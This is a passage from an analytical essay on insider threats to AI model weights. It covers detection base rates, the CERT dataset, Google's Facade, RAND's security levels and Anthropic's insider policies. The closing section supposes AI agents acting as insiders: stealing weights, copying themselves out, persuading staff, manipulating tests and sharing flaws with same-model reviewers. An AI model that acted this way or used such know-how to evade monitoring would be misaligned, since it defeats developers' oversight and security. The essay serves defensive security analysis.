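If the daily errors were independent, 92% of honest employees would get at least one flag a year. In practice, the errors would probably fall repeatedly on people with unusual jobs or hours.

The base-rate fallacy is judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare its target is. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the example of a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that missed nothing could wrongly flag only about one record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be genuine. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% of all alarms would be genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. He assumed these figures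 for outsiders, but the same arithmetic applies to insiders. The company of 5,000 would need a daily false-alarm rate of about one in 280,000 for half its flags to be right.

Waiting for a second signal can help. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of this general kind, on the grounds that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring signals makes the detector useless. If the people flagged in the single check went through a second, independent test with the same error rates, 89% of those flagged twice would be thieves. But the second test may wrongly flag someone for the same reason as the first, such as an unusual project. If it flagged half of the honest people from the first check again, only 14% of those flagged twice would be thieves.

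### How behavioural detection works

Behavioural detection looks for departures from normal activity. Systems differ, but many combine these steps.

1. The software learns a baseline for each person. If an engineer reads 40 gigabytes on an average day, with a standard deviation of 10, a day with 90 gigabytes is five standard deviations above the average.
2. It compares the person with a peer group. If the whole team reads 90 gigabytes that day because a release is due, the engineer's figure is less suspicious.
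3. It links events into a sequence, such as a large download, then an archive, then a transfer to a drive.
4. It combines the results into a score, and analysts review the people or events with the highest scores.

The first two steps work poorly for an engineer who regularly copies whole models, because both the engineer's baseline and the team's already include the behaviour that a theft requires. A patient thief can also increase their normal activity gradually. How well the third step works depends on how much history the software analyses. A system that analyses one week at a time may process the download in one week and the archive in the next, and flag neither.

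*A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, simple rules and thresholds produced 79.7 false alarms a day, while a system that combined evidence from behaviour, email and sequences of events produced 6.3. Another method in the same tests produced only 0.42 a day, but it found almost no insiders. The benchmark is CERT's synthetic dataset, although the paper calls it "a real enterprise insider-threat dataset". *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) also wrongly describes CERT's logs as real-world data.

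### CERT's synthetic dataset

CERT and the company ExactData produced the dataset for DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which wanted test data for detection software. The data is synthetic because real logs of employees' behaviour would have raised privacy and legal problems. The dataset is separate from CERT's collection of real cases.

In *Bridging the Gap*, Glasser and Lindauer simulated 500 days of workstation activity at a large organisation. Their program gave each imaginary employee a place in the organisation, friends, computers, interests, personality traits and a level of job satisfaction. These attributes affected each other, so layoffs among someone's colleagues lowered that person's satisfaction, which in turn made them less punctual. The researchers then added a few thefts and other incidents, planned with counter-intelligence experts. In one, an angry employee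 who has survived a round of layoffs starts keeping irregular hours and uploads company documents to Dropbox.

Anyone can use the synthetic data freely, and researchers know which users are the thieves. But Glasser and Lindauer had no comparable real data, so their choice of parameters was "largely ad hoc". A detector that connects irregular hours with theft may only have learned a rule that the designers wrote into the data. Glasser and Lindauer explain that the data can test whether software correctly finds the 0.1% of staff who use USB drives most, but not whether those people are more likely to be malicious. The synthetic logs were also much cleaner than the real ones that DARPA's programme later used.

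Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) at Google argue in *Facade* that the simulated staff behave too predictably, so tests on them may understate false alarms in a large company.

In *Chimera*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked five security experts to rate the realism of 100 log entries from each of several datasets. CERT's entries averaged 1.78 out of 5, while entries from a competition between real students averaged 4.25. Yu and colleagues also trained four detectors on CERT's data. On CERT's own test data, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96, where F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right, and 1 is perfect. On data from three other simulated companies, three of the four detectors flagged everything. Because 30% of the test items were attacks, 30% of their alarms were right. If one employee in 1,000 were a thief, flagging everyone would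 make only 0.1% of the alarms right.

Yu and colleagues used language models to create the other three companies and had an interest in showing that their data was better, so their test doesn't establish how the detectors would perform at a real company. It does show that a high score on CERT's data can disappear when the data changes.

### Detectors that use language models

Language models can read emails and chat messages as well as counts of logins and downloads. *DMFI* (2025) tested models tuned for this purpose on two releases of CERT's data. The best version caught about 93% of the malicious activity, and about 95% of its alarms were correct. Its false-alarm rates were 0.9% and 1.1%.

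That last figure depends on how common the attacks were. Together, the published rates imply that about one test item in six was malicious. With one thief per 1,000 staff, only 9% of the same detector's alerts would be correct, close to the one in twelve calculated above.

*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models, none tuned for detecting insiders, on a simulated company with three problem employees. One of the three had only left a password in some code, and the main results exclude him. All ten models caught the other two, but most also flagged one of the 48 innocent employees during a period when nobody was doing anything wrong. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 39 of them, which Flynt calls "a review system" rather than a detection system. One false flag among 48 people is a rate of 2.1%, which would be about 100 people in a company of 5,000. With so few people, the test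 can't distinguish a detector that wrongly flags 1% of staff from one that wrongly flags 0.01%.

The most revealing mistake was to suspect Chris, an employee who was tricked into giving up his credentials when a malicious colleague telephoned him. The colleague entered his account 17 minutes later. All ten models connected the call with the login, but eight still classified Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two, Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6, cleared him because his usual sessions had continued on his own devices during the colleague's session. Newer models may reason better about such evidence, but they are still limited to what the logs contain.

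An employer that questions someone because a detector flagged them should be able to say what the detector reacted to. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) gives reason to distrust such explanations. It tested them for several detectors on CERT's data, and three of four attempts to replicate a result with a retrained or different model failed.

### Fifteen volunteers at Google

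None of the studies above involved real insiders or a working company. Broader research on security alerts has a similar weakness. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that only nine of 87 core studies used real alert data or a live system.

Kantchelian and colleagues come closer to detecting such an insider with Facade, a system Google has used since 2018 to look for unusual access to documents, databases and internal websites. Facade represents each resource by the people who have opened it before, and each employee by the people they meet, review code with and share managers with. It needs no examples of theft because it learns which employees and resources belong together by comparing real accesses with false ones, made by pairing one employee's action with another employee's description.

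In theory, its score ranks accesses by a quantity called lift:

P(resource and employee type) / [P(resource) × P(employee type)]

A lift well below 1 means that people like this employee open the resource much less often than chance would suggest. Suppose a folder accounts for 0.1% of all accesses at the company but 5% of those by the team that owns it. The team's lift is 50, so its visits look normal. If the folder accounts for 0.001% of accountants' accesses, their lift is 0.01, and an accountant who opens it gets a high score.

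To test Facade, 15 Google employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their usual work, such as AI research, including model weights. Each day the researchers ranked staff by their activity over the previous week. At ten audits a day in a company of more than 100,000 people, they would have found three or four of the 15. This is a good result, because ten random audits a day would almost certainly have found none. But most of the 15 would still have escaped, and the calculation assumes that analysts recognise every attacker they audit.

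Most audits would still concern innocent people. If 100 of Google's 100,000 staff stole in a year and Facade found the same share of them, 2,500 audits would identify about 23 thieves, or roughly one per hundred audits. Checking single events would take even more audits. The highest-ranked action by a volunteer was in the top 0.0003% of events, and Google records about ten billion events a year, so checking that share would mean 30,000 audits a year.

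The volunteers didn't take any data out, and they were easier to find because they were told to leave their own field. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that Facade is unsuitable for catching an employee who abuses files directly relevant to their job. If an engineer fine-tunes a model, Facade treats their access to its weights as normal because they and their colleagues are the people who usually open them. Google had been using Facade for about four years when Ding made his first upload, and an outside tip exposed his main theft.

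Facade also ignores an unusual access if enough people with similar colleagues do something similar at about the same time, since they probably share a business reason. This greatly reduced false alarms for internal websites, but it could hide teammates who steal together.

Kantchelian and colleagues report that Facade found several previously unknown malicious events in its first weeks of use. They don't say exactly how many, or how many innocent people analysts investigated to find them, so this result doesn't show how well Facade works against real insiders.

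### The cost to employees

Some employers add personnel records to the score. G-Research suggests using data on unexplained absences, promotions and discipline. Even if a disciplinary record tripled the risk of theft, from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000, then 997 of every 1,000 people with such a record would still be innocent. MITRE's observable human indicators, such as remote work, have the same limitation.

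Personnel data is more useful for deciding which alarm to check first. If two engineers make similar unexplained copies and one has just resigned, the company has good reason to start with that engineer. Health and private finances are harder to justify as indicators. An employee who slurs their words may have low blood sugar, and staff who think treatment for depression counts against them may avoid seeking it.

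Google's limits on Facade are a reasonable model for other employers. The system uses information about staff that is already visible inside the company and excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general web browsing. Google tells employees how the system works and checks whether certain groups of staff turn up too often in the results. These measures reduce the intrusion on employees' privacy, but they don't help someone an analyst has wrongly investigated.

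Monitoring might also create some of the grievances it is meant to detect. OODA Loop's *Is Your Insider Threat Risk Management Program Ripe for Innovation?* quotes CERT's parent institute as saying that employees can turn against an employer that responds to their problems in a "maladaptive" way. This fits CERT's sabotage cases, in which some sanctions made matters worse. However, this evidence is about how managers treat troubled staff, not about monitoring. To measure the effect of monitoring, researchers would need to compare similar teams with and without it.

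Until they do, an employer can at least avoid treating an alarm as an accusation. G-Research advises that even several matching signals show only that an investigation may be needed. An analyst can first check, without telling the employee's manager, whether a colleague requested the copy or the team was preparing a release. In Flynt's simulation, a careful analyst would have found that Chris was a victim and a useful witness.

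### A narrow rule on a rare action

A company can avoid much of the base-rate problem by watching for something that honest staff almost never do. At the invented developer, researchers now run their jobs through a service, and engineers move weights only through approved transfers. Nobody needs to read a large part of the weights any other way, so the company can raise an alarm at any bulk read that doesn't match a job or an approval.

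Suppose there are five approved transfers a week, or 260 a year, and clerical mistakes leave 1% without a matching record. The rule then produces about three false alarms a year. If each of the ten people with access has a 0.1% yearly chance of turning malicious, the company can expect one thief in a century, so nearly every alarm will be false. But with only three alarms a year, the company can investigate each one properly by checking who approved the copy and where it went.

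The rule works only because the company changed how people reach the weights. Under the old arrangement, 28 researchers each running five jobs a day from their own accounts would have triggered the rule 140 times a day. Axelsson warns designers against any rule with "even a remote chance" of reacting to harmless activity.

Narrow rules miss some thefts. A thief might read the weights in small pieces, so the company should total each person's reads over months. Copying a whole disk needs its own rule, and no rule of this kind will expose a thief whose accomplice approved the transfer. Kantchelian and colleagues agree that well-tuned rules are excellent at catching the behaviour they describe, but think it nearly impossible to write one for every method.

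Decoys are another way to make a suspicious action rare. A company can store a fake model that no task requires and watch who opens it. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (2026), a mathematical study of decoys, finds that the right number of suspicious contacts to require before acting depends partly on how harmful it is to miss an insider compared with accusing an innocent person. Requiring more contacts doesn't always reduce false accusations, because the company may need more decoys or longer monitoring to catch as many insiders. A decoy could expose someone searching for weights, but an engineer who knows where the real files are has no reason to open it.

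A fast portable drive can copy the developer's one terabyte in 33 minutes, so an analyst who reads the alarm the next morning can only investigate a completed theft. Because the rule raises about three false alarms a year, the company can let it stop the copy automatically and investigate afterwards. It couldn't do that with a detector that wrongly flags 50 people every day.

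## What do AI developers' security standards require against insiders?

AI developers have begun to publish standards for protecting their models, partly so that outsiders can judge them. The kinds of insiders that developers claim to stop vary by standard.

### Insiders in RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 should stop amateurs, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels are benchmarks for comparison, and nobody certifies companies against them. RAND based them on published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats.

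RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and experts then rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. A measure against a given method is first required at the lowest security level whose matching class of attacker scores above 1 for that method. RAND therefore derived its controls from a list of attacks, but it didn't follow ATT&CK's structure because the researchers wanted to concentrate on weights and write for readers outside computer security. Their own categories include physical break-ins and attackers' recruitment of staff.

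The recruitment category covers bribery and persuasion, extortion, and candidates whom an adversary trains before they apply. It also covers pressure on the company, such as from an investor. RAND points out that recruiters don't have to reveal whom they work for. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone who claims to want to slow it down. Training that only warns staff about foreign spies would prepare them poorly for that approach.

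SL2 leaves insiders out of its threat model, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that commits to SL2 is therefore not committing to defend against its own staff. Some SL2 measures would hinder insiders anyway, such as keeping weights only on servers. Some developers may not do even this, since according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops.

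| Level | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|
| SL2 | None aimed at insiders, but weights stay on servers and the company logs every sensitive action |
| SL3 | Limits on the number of people with access, approval by several people, limits on outgoing data, an insider threat programme, screening every six months, tests by outsiders who receive employee credentials |
| SL4 | Output limits built into the hardware, a 24-hour wait before changes to the code that guards the weights, stricter vetting for people with direct access, occasional integrity tests |
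| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone, and staff who handle sensitive material receive physical protection |

At SL3, at most 100 people may run their own code on the weights, under an output limit. At most 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 may copy them. Each copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

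The vetting at SL4 follows the US programme for people who handle nuclear weapons. SL4's physical rules also guard against collusion, since even two people together can't reach the machines without further approval. SL5 includes bodyguards to protect against extortion, which most of the controls discussed so far don't address. RAND judged in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5.

### How tight the output limit has to be

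For staff who run their own code on the weights, RAND suggests keeping total output below, for example, 1% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 10 gigabytes a year, or about 27 megabytes a day. The gigabyte-a-day limit in the earlier example was 36 times higher.

RAND also suggests allowing each approved researcher to take out one gigabyte a month, with a cap of perhaps 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 gigabytes a year, or 60% of a one-terabyte model. This allowance is compatible with RAND's earlier suggestion only if the model is about 60 terabytes or larger.

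The allowance still works well against one person. A lone researcher would need almost 21 years to remove a copy shrunk to a quarter of its size, but someone who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the data, which would take the lone researcher a little over eight years and the person with 50 accounts two months. A developer therefore needs to limit the total amount of data removed as well as the amount each person can remove.

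### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk, but they disagreed about two of the main remedies. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Some thought output limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others expected them to cause severe disruption for little benefit.

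The experts also agreed more on which measures belong at each level than on which are most effective. A company that can implement only half of SL3 therefore gets little help in choosing which half. The calculations above favour reducing the number of people with access, but they depend on invented probabilities, and neither they nor the experts' opinions test how well the measures work.

One SL3 measure, training staff to report suspicious behaviour, has some case evidence behind it. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, someone had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. That is a good reason to give staff somewhere to report it, but more than 60% of cases had no such observation on record.

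In July 2026, RAND extended the framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. The extension lists 44 attack methods and has its own five levels. RAND adds that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, but this is a guess about the industry and doesn't establish what any particular company does.

### Whom Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers

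Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, so readers can compare its promises over time. The voluntary policy began in 2023 with what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments, which required the company to introduce stricter safeguards, including better protection against theft, if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in a specified way.

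Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets out the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal model weights. These include criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and "internal employees".

Anthropic limits the last item in a footnote, promising robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, which comes from people with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process the weights. The promise excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have persistent access or can request temporary access, and insiders whom a state has compromised. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so an inexperienced engineer who can request an hour's access counts as a sophisticated insider.

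At the hypothetical developer, the ASL-3 standard's exclusion would cover all 50 people who could originally copy the weights, and the ten who still could after the changes. In CERT's 24 cases of theft for business advantage, 21 of the thieves had authorised access to what they took. If people who steal weights resemble those in CERT's cases, the standard excludes most of the thieves a developer should expect.

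ASL-3 covered more insiders until 14 May 2025, because Anthropic explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. That same month, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). A critic can fairly object that the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. ASL-3 is also easy to confuse with RAND's SL3, which is designed to stop insiders who do have access to the weights.

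The best defence of excluding some people from the scope is that a company can restrict them without claiming to stop them. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding list of planned controls, many of which apply to the people it later excluded. It planned to replace permanent high-level access to the weights with temporary access that required a stated reason, a colleague's approval and a prompt on a hardware key. Researchers would get tools that didn't expose the weights directly. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic and two-person authorisation for access to the weights.

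It is also more honest to exclude a threat than to promise protection that nobody knows how to guarantee. But a public standard is useful mainly for what it commits the company to. If Anthropic dropped two-person authorisation, it could still argue that it met its standard, because the affected engineers were out of scope.

Anthropic says its security standard excludes states that target the company specifically, including through a compromised insider, because it expects further tests to confirm that the model wouldn't add much to those states' ability to do harm. This is reasonable if the state keeps the model for itself. It doesn't justify excluding an ordinary engineer who publishes the weights or sells them to a terrorist group, since one of the standard's aims is to keep the weights from terrorists.

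The status of a cloud provider's staff is also unclear. Anthropic promises to document how its models meet the standard on partners' premises, but doesn't specify in the footnote whether an insider has to be its own employee. An administrator at the provider who steals weights for a competitor could count as a corporate spy, who is in scope, or a sophisticated insider, who is out of scope.

Anthropic gives ATT&CK as an example of good practice for threat modelling. ATT&CK is a sensible choice for modelling outsiders and the last steps of an insider's theft, but its mitigations don't include two-person authorisation, which Anthropic adopted.

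### What changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its entire Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argues that if one careful developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

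Anthropic plans to keep its own protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, "humans as well as AI systems themselves", among other things.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry go much further, but the strictest apply only once models can automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. At that point, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should gain no significant ability to cause a catastrophe. Controls would have to restrict everyone, including the chief executive, and security against outside theft would be roughly at RAND's SL4. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

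Under version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic plans to monitor insiders more closely, but the aim of making even the most privileged ones harmless is only a recommendation. Keeping the ASL-3 protections doesn't by itself extend them to the people the 2025 footnote excluded. The blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* welcomes the new treatment of insiders but reads it too generously, as a requirement to protect against them.

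The new policy also changes what outsiders can check. Anthropic will publish a report every three to six months on its models' risks, the safeguards in place and how well they work. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information, although the trust that helps govern the company can also request one. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. About once a year, a third party will also check whether the company followed its main procedures. That check excludes "substantive outcomes", so it could confirm that a report appeared on time without anyone testing whether the weights can be copied.

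### Promises, reports and outside checks

The table compares RAND's SL3 with Anthropic's two policies. "Planned" and "promised" describe measures the company intends to take, and "reported" describes measures it claims to have taken.

| | RAND, SL3 | Anthropic, ASL-3 and earlier plans | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who counts as an insider | Employees, including those with access to the weights | Promised: protection against employees without access | Planned: monitoring of people and AI systems |
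| Number of people with access | 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Planned: as little access as possible, with no figure | No figure |
| Two-person authorisation | For copying weights and changing sensitive code | Planned in 2024, reported in 2025 | Promised: protections at least as strong as before, though details may change |
| Limits on outgoing data | Under 1% of the weights' size a year for staff who run their own code | Reported in 2025, as preliminary | As above |
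| Vetting | Background checks for all staff, screening every six months for those with access | Planned: an insider threat programme | No specific promise |
| Monitoring | Manual and automated checks, decoys | Planned: manual and automated checks, fake weights | Planned: logs of all critical development, searched by AI |
| Outside audit | Expert attackers who receive employee credentials | Planned: independent audits and expert attackers | Promised: a yearly review of procedure, and outside review of some risk reports |

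Everything in the two Anthropic columns is the company's own account. The most informative outside check would be a test in which someone with an engineer's permissions tried to take the weights. Neither policy specifically requires Anthropic to publish the result of such a test, and under the 2025 version the chief executive and one other senior officer decided whether the company met its own standard. Publishing the details would help a thief, but an auditor could publish whether the attempt succeeded without revealing how.

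### What the law adds

Binding law is much less specific than RAND's levels. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign it must set a security goal that covers insider threats. The Code's measures include background checks on people who have or could obtain access to unreleased weights. Its list of insider threats includes models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems.

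California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by people inside or outside the company, and to follow what they publish. Anthropic addresses these requirements in documents separate from its scaling policy. The law doesn't cap the number of people with access or require a second approver, so a developer's legal duty depends largely on how much it chose to promise.

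### AI agents as insiders

CERT defines an insider as an individual, but Anthropic's 2026 policy and the European code extend the idea to AI systems. They do so because an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, may have an account and permissions much like an engineer's, and so can skip the same stages of the intrusion kill chain as a human insider can.

Most ATT&CK techniques also apply to AI agents, because they are actions on computers. An agent can misuse a valid account, search a repository, gather files in one place, send them to outside storage and delete logs. The same controls also apply, including narrow permissions, output limits and logs that the agent can't edit. An agent can't carry a USB drive out of the building, but it might persuade a person to do so.

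The material on motive mostly doesn't apply to AI agents. An agent has no career to advance, no missed promotion and no resignation date that would prompt a check of its downloads. Of the nine human indicators that CrowdStrike lists, only two clearly apply: whether the insider has elevated permissions and whether the company is monitoring it. Background checks and the threat of prison don't apply either, and working at three in the morning isn't unusual for an agent.

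A developer has to examine the model's behaviour instead. Anthropic plans systematic assessments of how its models tend to behave, including tests by people who try to provoke bad behaviour. One advantage over vetting employees is that a company can offer the same model thousands of chances to steal a fake file before giving it access to a real one. The results may still mislead, because Anthropic acknowledges that models may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests.

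Two-person authorisation also needs rethinking when AI agents make the requests. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a model has a flaw that would lead it to steal weights. If an independent reviewer has the same chance of letting the theft through, the combined risk is one in a million. If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may share the flaw, and the risk could stay at one in 1,000. The same problem affects AI systems that search logs for misconduct by other AI systems. A human reviewer wouldn't share the flaw, but agents can send far more requests than a person has time to read.
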